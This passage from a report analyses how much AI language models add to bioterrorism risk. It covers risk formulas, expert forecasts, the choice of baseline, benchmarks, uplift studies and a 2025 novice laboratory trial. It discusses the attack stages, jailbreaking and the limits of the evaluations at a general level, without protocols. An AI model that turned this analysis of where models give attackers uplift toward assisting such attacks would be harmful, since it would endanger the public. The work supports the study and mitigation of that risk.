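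Multiplying the chances is correct only if each figure is the chance of passing a stage for someone who has already passed the earlier ones. Testing each stage on a separate group of volunteers does not measure this. Suppose that 20% of people pass stage 2 when tested on it alone, and 10% pass stage 3. If the two abilities are unrelated, 2% pass both. But if everyone who can pass stage 3 can also pass stage 2, then 10% pass both, and S is 0.005 instead of 0.001.

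The model's effect also depends on whether the people it helps at stage 3 can pass stage 2. Suppose it again doubles the share of people who pass stage 3, from 10% to 20%. If the additional people could already pass stage 2, S doubles to 0.01. If they all fail stage 2, S stays at 0.005, even though the model's test result at stage 3 is the same in both cases.

The number of attempts and the chance of success can also depend on each other. People who try only because of a model may be less able than those who would have tried anyway. In the example, if each additional attempt has a 0.0002 chance of success instead of 0.002, expected successes rise by a factor of 2.4 instead of six. The formula therefore treats each type of actor separately. Repeated tries raise the estimate, since an actor who can make three independent tries at stage 3 has a 27% chance of passing it instead of 10%.

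### An estimate with real categories

In GovAI's report on bioterrorism, Luca Righetti applied a similar formula to one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. He left out attacks by states and attacks using biological agents that do not spread, which he said need separate analysis. He sorted potential attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else.

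For each group he estimated how many people it contains, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would be caught or stopped, and what share would try in a given year. He also estimated the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does, using the same two values for all groups.

Righetti then supposed that AI systems enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped with planning, and that nobody added safeguards. His estimate of the annual chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Part of the rise comes from his assumption that people in the two groups without doctorates would become twice as likely to try. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed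 the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate was an increase from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The ranges are more informative than the central figures. Righetti's 90% range for deaths after the increase runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and the reviewers' range is similar. His central figures are medians, but expected harm is an average, which a few very high possibilities can pull far above the median. If his uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the average would be about four times his median of 14,000.

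### Few attacks and extreme consequences

The ranges are wide mainly because there is so little experience to learn from, a problem that the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists among the challenges of risk assessment. An insurer can estimate the cost of car accidents from thousands of claims a year, but large biological attacks are too rare for this method. If the annual risk of a deliberate epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is 0.3%, there is an 86% chance that 50 years will pass without one. That chance is 47% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and about 5% if it is 6%. Fifty years without such an epidemic would therefore be evidence against an annual risk as high as 6%, but it could not reliably distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one five times as high.

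Consequences are just as hard to estimate because a few extreme events can account for almost all the harm. If 99 of every 100 successful attacks kill ten people and the other one kills a million, the average is about 10,000 deaths per attack. An analyst with records of 50 attacks would probably have seen none of the large ones, and so would put the average at ten.

A more detailed model does not make up for missing data. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment intended as the basis for new assessments every two years. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) identified mathematical and statistical mistakes in it, and models far more detailed than the available data could support.

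The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* reports that the reviewers also criticised the department for failing to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. An attacker who can choose among routes will prefer those that combine a good chance of success with great damage. An analyst who estimates A, S and C separately and multiplies their averages will miss this preference and underestimate the risk.

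### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid numbers and use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood categories against severity categories in which each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. De Haro's method for laboratories, for example, plots consequences this way. A matrix is quick to fill in and gives people from different professions something to discuss.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found serious mathematical defects in these grids. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating or rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and two assessors can give opposite ratings to the same risk. Cox also showed that when severe events tend to be rarer than mild ones, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

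Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a grid of four cells. Hazards that are low on both scales receive a low rating, those high on both receive a high rating, and the rest receive a medium one. Frequency falls as severity rises, so that frequency equals some fixed number minus severity. For illustration, let that number be 0.75 and let the line between low and high be 0.5 on both scales. Three hazards then come out as follows:

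| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Rating in the matrix | Risk (frequency × severity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and common | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| In between | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| Severe and rare | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

The hazard with the lowest rating has more than twice the risk of the other two. With these numbers, every hazard in the medium cells has a risk below 0.125 and every hazard in the low cell has a risk above it, so the ratings put every such pair in the wrong order and are less accurate than a random ranking.

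*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably receive the top rating for frequency. The ten-pound leak would rate higher for severity, and therefore for risk, even though the small spills add up to more than 50 pounds a week.

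Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on twelve infection hazards from blood transfusions in Canada, whose frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The matrix correctly separated the low risks from the medium ones, although risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The matrix ranked risks wrongly only after they added four artificial hazards based on the trend in the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them.

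This defence applies only partly to biosecurity. Vatanpour and colleagues could check their matrix because they had data on how often blood donors carried each infection, and nobody has equivalent data for biological attacks. The severity scale also fits poorly, because the British health service criteria they adapted put any incident leading to death in the highest category, so a single death and a pandemic could end up in the same cell. A matrix can help a committee set aside trivial hazards, but it is a poor way to choose between a scenario with many novices and modest harm and one with a few skilled actors and enormous harm, because the more frequent scenario is the less severe one.

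### The Forecasting Research Institute study

These estimates rest on expert judgement. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests collecting it with structured methods such as Delphi, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. The best-known figures come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute described as the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

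The panel consisted of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. Most (78%) had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Recruiting through workshops and think tanks may have favoured people already concerned about the subject. However, the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their record in geopolitical forecasting, gave similar results.

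The Forecasting Research Institute asked each participant for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then gave new probabilities for 13 scenarios, each of which assumed that language models had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. One scenario involved the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Separately, participants forecast the risk with and without protective measures, assuming that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus.

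| Scenario | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year, since the question set a minimum of 100,000 deaths and no maximum.

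The measures in the last row removed about nine-tenths of the increase above 0.3%, but they were demanding. Developers would have to keep the parameters of the most capable models private and protect them against jailbreaking (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards), and major economies would have to require synthesis companies to screen both customers and orders. The forecast of 0.4% is also a reduction from 1.25%, so it does not show what the measures would achieve in the virology test scenario.

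Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that o3, an OpenAI model, had already done so by April 2025. The participants' forecast of a 1.5% annual risk was for a world in which models had reached that score. Such a world might differ in other ways too, such as faster progress in AI generally, so the forecast does not isolate the effect of the ability that the test measures. The o3 result therefore does not establish that the annual risk has been 1.5% since April 2025.

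A later survey by the same institute gives more reason for caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Although o3 had already matched virologists' test score, the median forecast was 0.3%, compared with 1.5% in the earlier survey. The panel and the question were different, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that people reacted less to the actual test score than the first panel had to a hypothetical one.

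"Human-caused" included accidents in the later survey, so even its 0.3% is not an estimate of bioterrorism alone.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Parry and colleagues also asked their panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before they were released, so those forecasts could later be checked. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices with only the internet to complete all three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were about 7% and 5%. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that the people who know most about laboratory work can best predict how novices will perform in a laboratory.

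The two studies found that experts underestimated how quickly a model would pass a difficult virology test but overestimated how much models would help beginners in the laboratory. No simple correction, such as doubling every forecast, would fix both errors. A plausible explanation is that the experts expected ability on the test and usefulness in the laboratory to develop together. If so, the forecast of 1.5% may be too high for the models that first passed the test, but could still be reasonable for later models that provide better practical help.

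After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which models raised novices' success rate fivefold, they put the outbreak risk at 0.7%, roughly double the original level. It seems sensible that the risk would rise less than the success rate, since practical skill is only one of the things an attacker needs.

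Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the first round of the later survey, the middle half of the outbreak forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, after participants had seen the results and each other's forecasts. They may have learned from the evidence or moved towards the group's view.

Forecasters also disagree more when they have fewer past events to work from. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compared superforecasters with biological risk experts in an earlier tournament on catastrophic risks. The gap between the two groups was smallest for a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen, where superforecasters gave a median of 1% and experts 0.85%. Both groups can draw on many past natural epidemics. For the other biological risks, superforecasters generally gave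 lower figures than the experts.

Asking people about smaller steps might make their judgements easier to check, but it takes more of their time. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), describes formal elicitation as often costly and slow. Using a cyberattack as its example, it treats as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model helps with a single step of an attack. Some participants wanted to explore using language models as simulated experts, while others objected that little evidence supports the method. In biosecurity, the simulated expert might also share the blind spots of the model under assessment.

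Forecasts are still useful despite these problems. A developer has to decide about a release whether or not it writes down a forecast, and writing one down exposes assumptions that others can challenge. But these forecasts are too uncertain to settle a decision when a small change would move the estimate across the company's stated risk tolerance.

### The dispute over the baseline

Any estimate of marginal risk depends on what attackers are assumed to have without the model. RAND (2024) randomly assigned teams to plan a fictional attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, then compared the results. Its baseline was the information available online in the summer of 2023. The U.S. AI Safety Institute instead tells developers to compare a new model with the tools malicious actors already have, including existing models. By late 2026 those tools include far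 more capable models than any RAND tested, so a new model could add much less risk against the Institute's baseline than against RAND's.

Neither baseline gives the correct total when the risks added by several developers' models are summed. Suppose that two companies release equally capable models in the same month. Either model alone would raise an attacker's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.002, and having both raises it no further, so the actual increase is 0.001. Each model adds nothing compared with a world that already contains the other, and 0.001 compared with a world without AI, so the two estimates sum to zero under the first baseline and 0.002 under the second.

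A baseline of existing models also changes as new models are released. If each of ten successive models raises the chance of success by a fifth over its predecessor, every developer can truthfully report a small increase. By the tenth release, though, the chance would be more than six times what it was at the start, without anyone having had to approve an increase of that size.

The case for using existing models as the baseline anyway is that the comparison fits a developer's decision about whether to release a model. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, holding the model back does not make anyone safer and deprives doctors and scientists of a useful tool. This argument is good as long as the alternative is equivalent and will stay available. Two models with the same test scores may have very different safeguards, and a second model gives an attacker another chance if the first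 refuses. A rival can also withdraw its model or strengthen its safeguards, unless it has published the parameters. And if every company justifies its releases by pointing to the others, none has a reason to improve first.

If a company's own earlier models count towards the baseline, each new release can look safer because the company has already released something similar. Excluding those models would remove that advantage without holding the company responsible for the risk from its competitors' models.

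Comparing each model with a world without AI captures risk that builds up through small increases from one model to the next, but it seems unfair to a company that enters the market late with a model no better than existing ones. One reply is that the increase in risk can be measured without assigning blame for it. A government can use the total increase to decide whether it needs to strengthen synthesis screening or disease surveillance, even if no single company caused most of it.

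A baseline without AI is also becoming harder to measure in practice. As Transformer notes, AI-generated summaries now appear in ordinary web searches, so an experimenter who gives volunteers "only the internet" may also be giving them a language model. A fixed baseline therefore needs a date and a record of what people could do at that time, preferably one made before the tools changed.

Even when a baseline is tied to a date, people can disagree about what was available then. A useful baseline measures what a particular type of actor would have managed to find and use, which may be much less than what was online. Early sceptics said that language models could tell malicious people nothing they could not already find with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replied in Transformer that typing a question and receiving a complete answer is starkly different from looking for the pieces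 yourself and probably failing.

Once a developer has the test results, it can make both comparisons with little extra work. The comparison with current alternatives is more useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, provided that the developer excludes its own earlier models and checks that the alternatives are equivalent. The comparison with a fixed date shows how much the whole industry has changed the risk since that date. No single company can do much about that total, so the figure is most useful to governments and to developers willing to act together.

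## Measuring what a model adds: question sets, expert review and laboratory trials

To estimate marginal risk, a developer needs to know how much its model improves a person's chance of completing each stage of an attack. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean helping people make a biological weapon and counting how many succeed. Testers therefore measure safer substitutes and infer the improvement from the results. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes the main types of evaluation, which the table lists from least to most realistic.

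| Evaluation | What the tester observes | What the developer infers | What can break the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question set | How many questions the model answers correctly | The model knows enough to advise someone in a laboratory | Real users may ask worse questions and fail to notice wrong answers |
| Task evaluation | Whether the model completes a job, such as designing a DNA sequence | The model could do that part of the work for a user | The job may be easier than the real one, or may not be what holds people back |
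| Expert assessment | What specialists think of the model's answers | The answers would be useful to an attacker | Specialists may misjudge what would work, or what a novice could use |
| Uplift study without laboratory work | How well people do on written or computer tasks with and without the model | The model would help similar people in a real project | A good plan may fail at the bench |
| Laboratory uplift trial | How often people complete physical tasks with and without the model | The model would help similar people do dangerous work | Few participants, missing stages, harmless materials, outdated models |

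### Harmless substitutes and comparison models

Even a laboratory trial uses a substitute for the real task. The Institute calls a harmless task that closely resembles misuse a "safe proxy", such as making a benign virus with techniques similar to those a dangerous one would require. Where no good proxy exists, testers can use a single step that an attacker would have to complete, or a different task that draws on the same abilities. They can also set an easier task, since a model that fails it would presumably fail the harder one. The Institute sees limited value in easier tasks because leading models often match human experts on them, but it makes an exception for designing biological agents and testing them on a computer.

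A proxy is informative only if it really resembles the dangerous task. If the benign virus is easier to work with than the dangerous one, success with it will overstate what the participants could do. The Institute recommends that developers ask scientific and national security experts to judge the resemblance, write down their assumptions and use several proxies. Outsiders can rarely check that judgement, because publishing a full account of the resemblance could help an attacker.

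A developer without a laboratory can compare its model with a better-understood one. Suppose researchers found in a trial that model A gave novices little help. If model B does worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, B's developer can reasonably expect B to give little help too.

The Institute's own example is less convincing. In it, model A provides "sufficient uplift" for making a virus, and the developer of model B concludes from B's lower score that the risk is manageable. But a model can score lower than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. The method works when the comparison model has proved to be weak and the new model is weaker. It cannot show that the risk is manageable for a model more capable than any that researchers have tested in a laboratory.

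### The Virology Capabilities Test

Developers can cheaply rerun a question set on every new model. The best-known set in this field, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help.

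The question format helps explain why experts scored only 22%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes questions with four to ten statements each, from which the test-taker must pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

All-or-nothing scoring widens the differences between test-takers. If a question has five statements and test-takers judge each one independently, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get the whole question right 22% of the time, and someone who judges 90% correctly will do so 59% of the time. The gap between experts and models could therefore reflect a real but much smaller difference in how often each judges a single statement correctly.

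The test is also a proxy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, notes that the questions cover methods with potential dual-use relevance but exclude explicitly hazardous material. The developer used only the text-only questions. It says the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, so it presumably used a different edition from the one with 322. A score on the remaining 107 questions does not measure whether a model can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment, which a struggling novice might well send it.

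The format of the questions can also inflate a model's score. The Institute warns that models can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating the other options, and suggests comparing the results with open-ended versions. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to an older set of biology questions called LAB-Bench, gives an idea of the size of the effect. Its questions require open answers and often require the model to find a source or work from a file. Accuracy was lower than on LAB-Bench in every family of tasks, by 26% to 46% depending on the model.

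Another weakness of published questions is that their answers may be online. A few participants in the novice study found questions from two public sets posted in full, and the same pages may have been in a model's training data.

### Tasks that the model does itself

In a task evaluation, the model has to produce a piece of work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) covers tasks that combine biology with programming, and lets the model act as an agent, running software and taking many steps without a person directing each one. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. The researchers also tested one result physically, and a laboratory robot successfully assembled DNA using instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The scores exclude cases in which a model refused, so they may overstate the help an ordinary user would get.

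A model's score also depends on the tools it has. The Institute cites pilot studies with its British counterpart in which models did better on tasks involving DNA and protein sequences once they could run code and use standard biology software. A developer that tests a model without such tools can underestimate what a resourceful user would get from it.

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to Hindustan Times. This finding alone does not show that a novice could carry out the protocols.

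Models do worse when they have to decide what to do. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can design their own experiments in simulations of real laboratories, most of them built on real laboratory data. The best model averaged less than 50 points out of 100. Anthropic released one of the tested models, Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026. Its most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. *TwinLab-Bench* does not concern biosecurity, but working out why an experiment keeps failing requires this kind of judgement.

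Developers have begun to test models on more of the routine work of a laboratory. On 6 November 2026, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks compiled from real experiments with the enzyme-design company Ligo. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) reports that the model must interpret microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings.

OpenAI went further by testing GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated project lasting several weeks. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to modify three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from its own mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so it is more relevant to the risk from a state or well-funded group than from a lone novice. OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not yet have a threshold for concerning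 results, and without one it is hard to see how a result could change a decision.

Another of OpenAI's tests avoids the problem of leaked answers by using 21 results that seven academics had not yet published. The model has to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. With so few results, luck could easily change the score.

### What experts can judge

Specialists can notice problems that fixed tests miss. The Institute describes two forms of expert assessment, which developers can combine. Specialists can grade the model's answers for accuracy and feasibility, or question the model at length as an attacker might.

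OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that lacked its usual restrictions. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. Turner quotes the verdict that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats.

That is mildly reassuring about one type of actor at one stage. A trained scientist would ask better questions, and someone using a known agent would not need creativity. The verdict also rests on the opinion of two people in an internal report, which OpenAI has understandably not published because the details could be dangerous. Following the Institute's advice to state the experts' backgrounds and criteria would help outsiders a little without revealing what the experts found.

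Experts may also be wrong about what helps beginners. They can judge whether a protocol is correct, but they fill in missing steps out of habit and may not notice that a beginner would be lost. The Institute suggests checking experts' ratings against success rates in uplift studies, which it generally considers more reliable evidence.

### Uplift on paper and at a computer

The first well-known uplift studies date from early 2024 and tested only planning. In RAND's study, teams had several weeks to plan a fictional attack, and those with a language model did not produce significantly more viable plans than those without one. OpenAI asked 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet gave slightly more accurate answers than those with the internet alone, but the difference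 was not statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023 and were small, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio ran the later study of novices doing computer-based tasks, published in February 2026. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using several language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, each with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

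After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline factor of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the two percentages is about three and a half. Some of the individual results were as follows:

| Question set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
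| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |

On the molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices who could consult it.

Novices with models outperformed the internet group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology design task, for which both groups received the scientific paper describing the underlying method. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Models may have helped on other tasks largely by finding the right information, an advantage that disappeared once everyone had it. The evidence for this is thin because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to the human participants.

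The novices were also poor judges of their own work. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for those without. Misplaced confidence matters more in a laboratory than on a written test, because a person can lose weeks carrying on with something that was wrong from the start.

The study's design limits how far its result generalizes. Only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants already had experience evaluating language models, unlike ordinary novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, which is weaker evidence than if they had said they had no difficulty.

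### The laboratory trial

The randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or were much shorter. Most of the researchers belong to Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

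Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

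The researchers set five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, with a benign virus as the proxy. They told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and the inventory of materials included irrelevant items. Participants could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

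Other results favoured the models slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that models probably had no large effect on the core tasks, but that there were some signs of modest help with the intermediate steps.

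So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had little power to detect a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

A later analysis pooled the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that access to language models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the three core tasks in the simple comparison, 0.24 to 2.62, measures something else and has the same upper limit by coincidence.

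If the statistical model's assumptions hold, the pooled interval makes it unlikely that these language models improved novices' chances on a typical task by much more than a factor of 2.6. It does not rule out a doubling or no effect. The interval describes the average novice, and a few people may have gained much more. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises testers to look closely at unusually successful participants, because one capable attacker is enough to cause harm.

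The interval also does not apply to a whole attack. Multiplying the chance of success by 1.42 at each of five independent stages would raise the chance of overall success almost sixfold. The trial gave no sign of gains compounding in this way, since the pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32. But the participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or carry their own product from one task to the next, so nobody knows how much the models would have helped with those parts.

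The trial's most important limitation is its age. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. Several generations of models have followed, but as of late 2026 this still appears to be the most recent public trial of its size. The safety classifiers were off, so they do not explain the weak result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating that result as an estimate of the worst case.

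### Why high scores did not become laboratory success

By the summer of 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even within their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. But participants in the trial, who could consult o3 at any time, were no more likely to complete the core tasks.

Chance could hide a moderate benefit in a small sample, but probably not one as large as the planners expected. The top of the interval for the core tasks is 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, or about 17%, which is less than half of the 40% the planners had assumed. Most of the shortfall must therefore have a cause other than chance.

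Part of the explanation may be that the tests measure the wrong thing. In 2025, Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, criticized biological evaluations because question sets in a tidy digital format cannot measure hands-on skill or whether a person could carry out the work. Hong and colleagues rely on this criticism and add that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know which question to ask or when an answer is wrong.

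Some evidence suggests that novices used the models badly. In the trial, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than the people consulting them. But trial participants who used models more did not do better at growing cells, so using them more would not by itself have solved the problem.

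Better use of a model helps only if its advice is correct. Novices in the computer study did better when they deferred more to the models, but in the laboratory, deferring to a model misled people when it was wrong. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for such errors in the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their reanalysis, a joint SecureBio and RAND project, focused on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, a problem that a model with enough information should be able to solve.

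Sixty participants with models requested materials, and according to the original coding, 56 of them asked for the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so it looked as if most had failed in the laboratory work. But many had requested several pieces, of which only some were correct, and the notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did, which is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% under the original coding.

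This substantially weakens the trial as proof that a lack of practical skill stops novices, because a large group never got as far as a fair test of that skill. If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway.

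They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts, so newer models may already have removed the obstacle they identified. They expect a future trial to find more uplift. SecureBio has an interest in this conclusion because it wrote the Virology Capabilities Test and would like its scores to be predictive. Correct advice in a replayed conversation also doesn't show that someone could complete the experiment.

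Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They conclude that inexperience is a weak defence, citing the thousands of students who learn laboratory work every year.

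The trial partly supports this claim. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone, which surprised the researchers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video can evidently convey some of what people call tacit knowledge. But more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, despite having a working laboratory and all the materials. Basic skills may be easy to learn individually but hard to combine. Jia and colleagues also claim that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. This claim matters most for risk and is the hardest to examine in public.

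Saturation, where models score too high for a test to distinguish between them, does not explain the 2025 result, but it makes the next one harder to predict. Models score 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is far above the experts' average but leaves room to improve. Nobody knows what a rise from 60% to 80% would mean for someone doing laboratory work.

Wrong advice from the models seems to explain a good part of the weak result in DNA assembly, and the difficulty of the practical work explains much of the rest. Wrong advice is likely to become less of a problem as models improve, so a developer releasing a model in late 2026 cannot rely on the trial, which tested weaker models, to show that its own is safe. High test scores do not show that novices using the model would succeed, either. Where evaluations conflict, the Institute advises erring on the side of caution, given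 the scale of the possible harm.

Another laboratory trial would reduce the uncertainty more than another question set. Time is a bigger obstacle than cost. The earlier trial took four people more than a year, and developers replace their models faster than that. It cost about $1.9 million, according to one researcher's lessons from the trial, published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The comparable estimates were $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

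Developers can use the results of each laboratory trial to decide what to test cheaply with question sets. The Institute suggests building these sets around the abilities that laboratory studies find to be critical. For example, a developer could ask every new model to help choose the pieces of DNA, using the novices' own clumsy wording, and check whether the advice is right. This would show whether a known obstacle had gone, but finding the next obstacle would still take people working in a laboratory.

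## Capability thresholds and the decisions they trigger

Forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk vary too widely for a company to sensibly decide on a release by comparing them with a limit. Most leading AI developers instead use a capability threshold, a rule that if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. Anthropic adopted such rules in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months (Anthropic, 2026).

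A capability threshold lets a developer base decisions on what its model can do, which it can test before release, without explicitly estimating how many people want to start an epidemic. Whoever writes the threshold still assumes that a model below it adds little risk, and that the safeguards are enough for a model above it. Both assumptions depend on how many attackers there are, how often they would succeed and how many people they would kill. Developers usually make these assumptions without giving figures.

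### The thresholds in force

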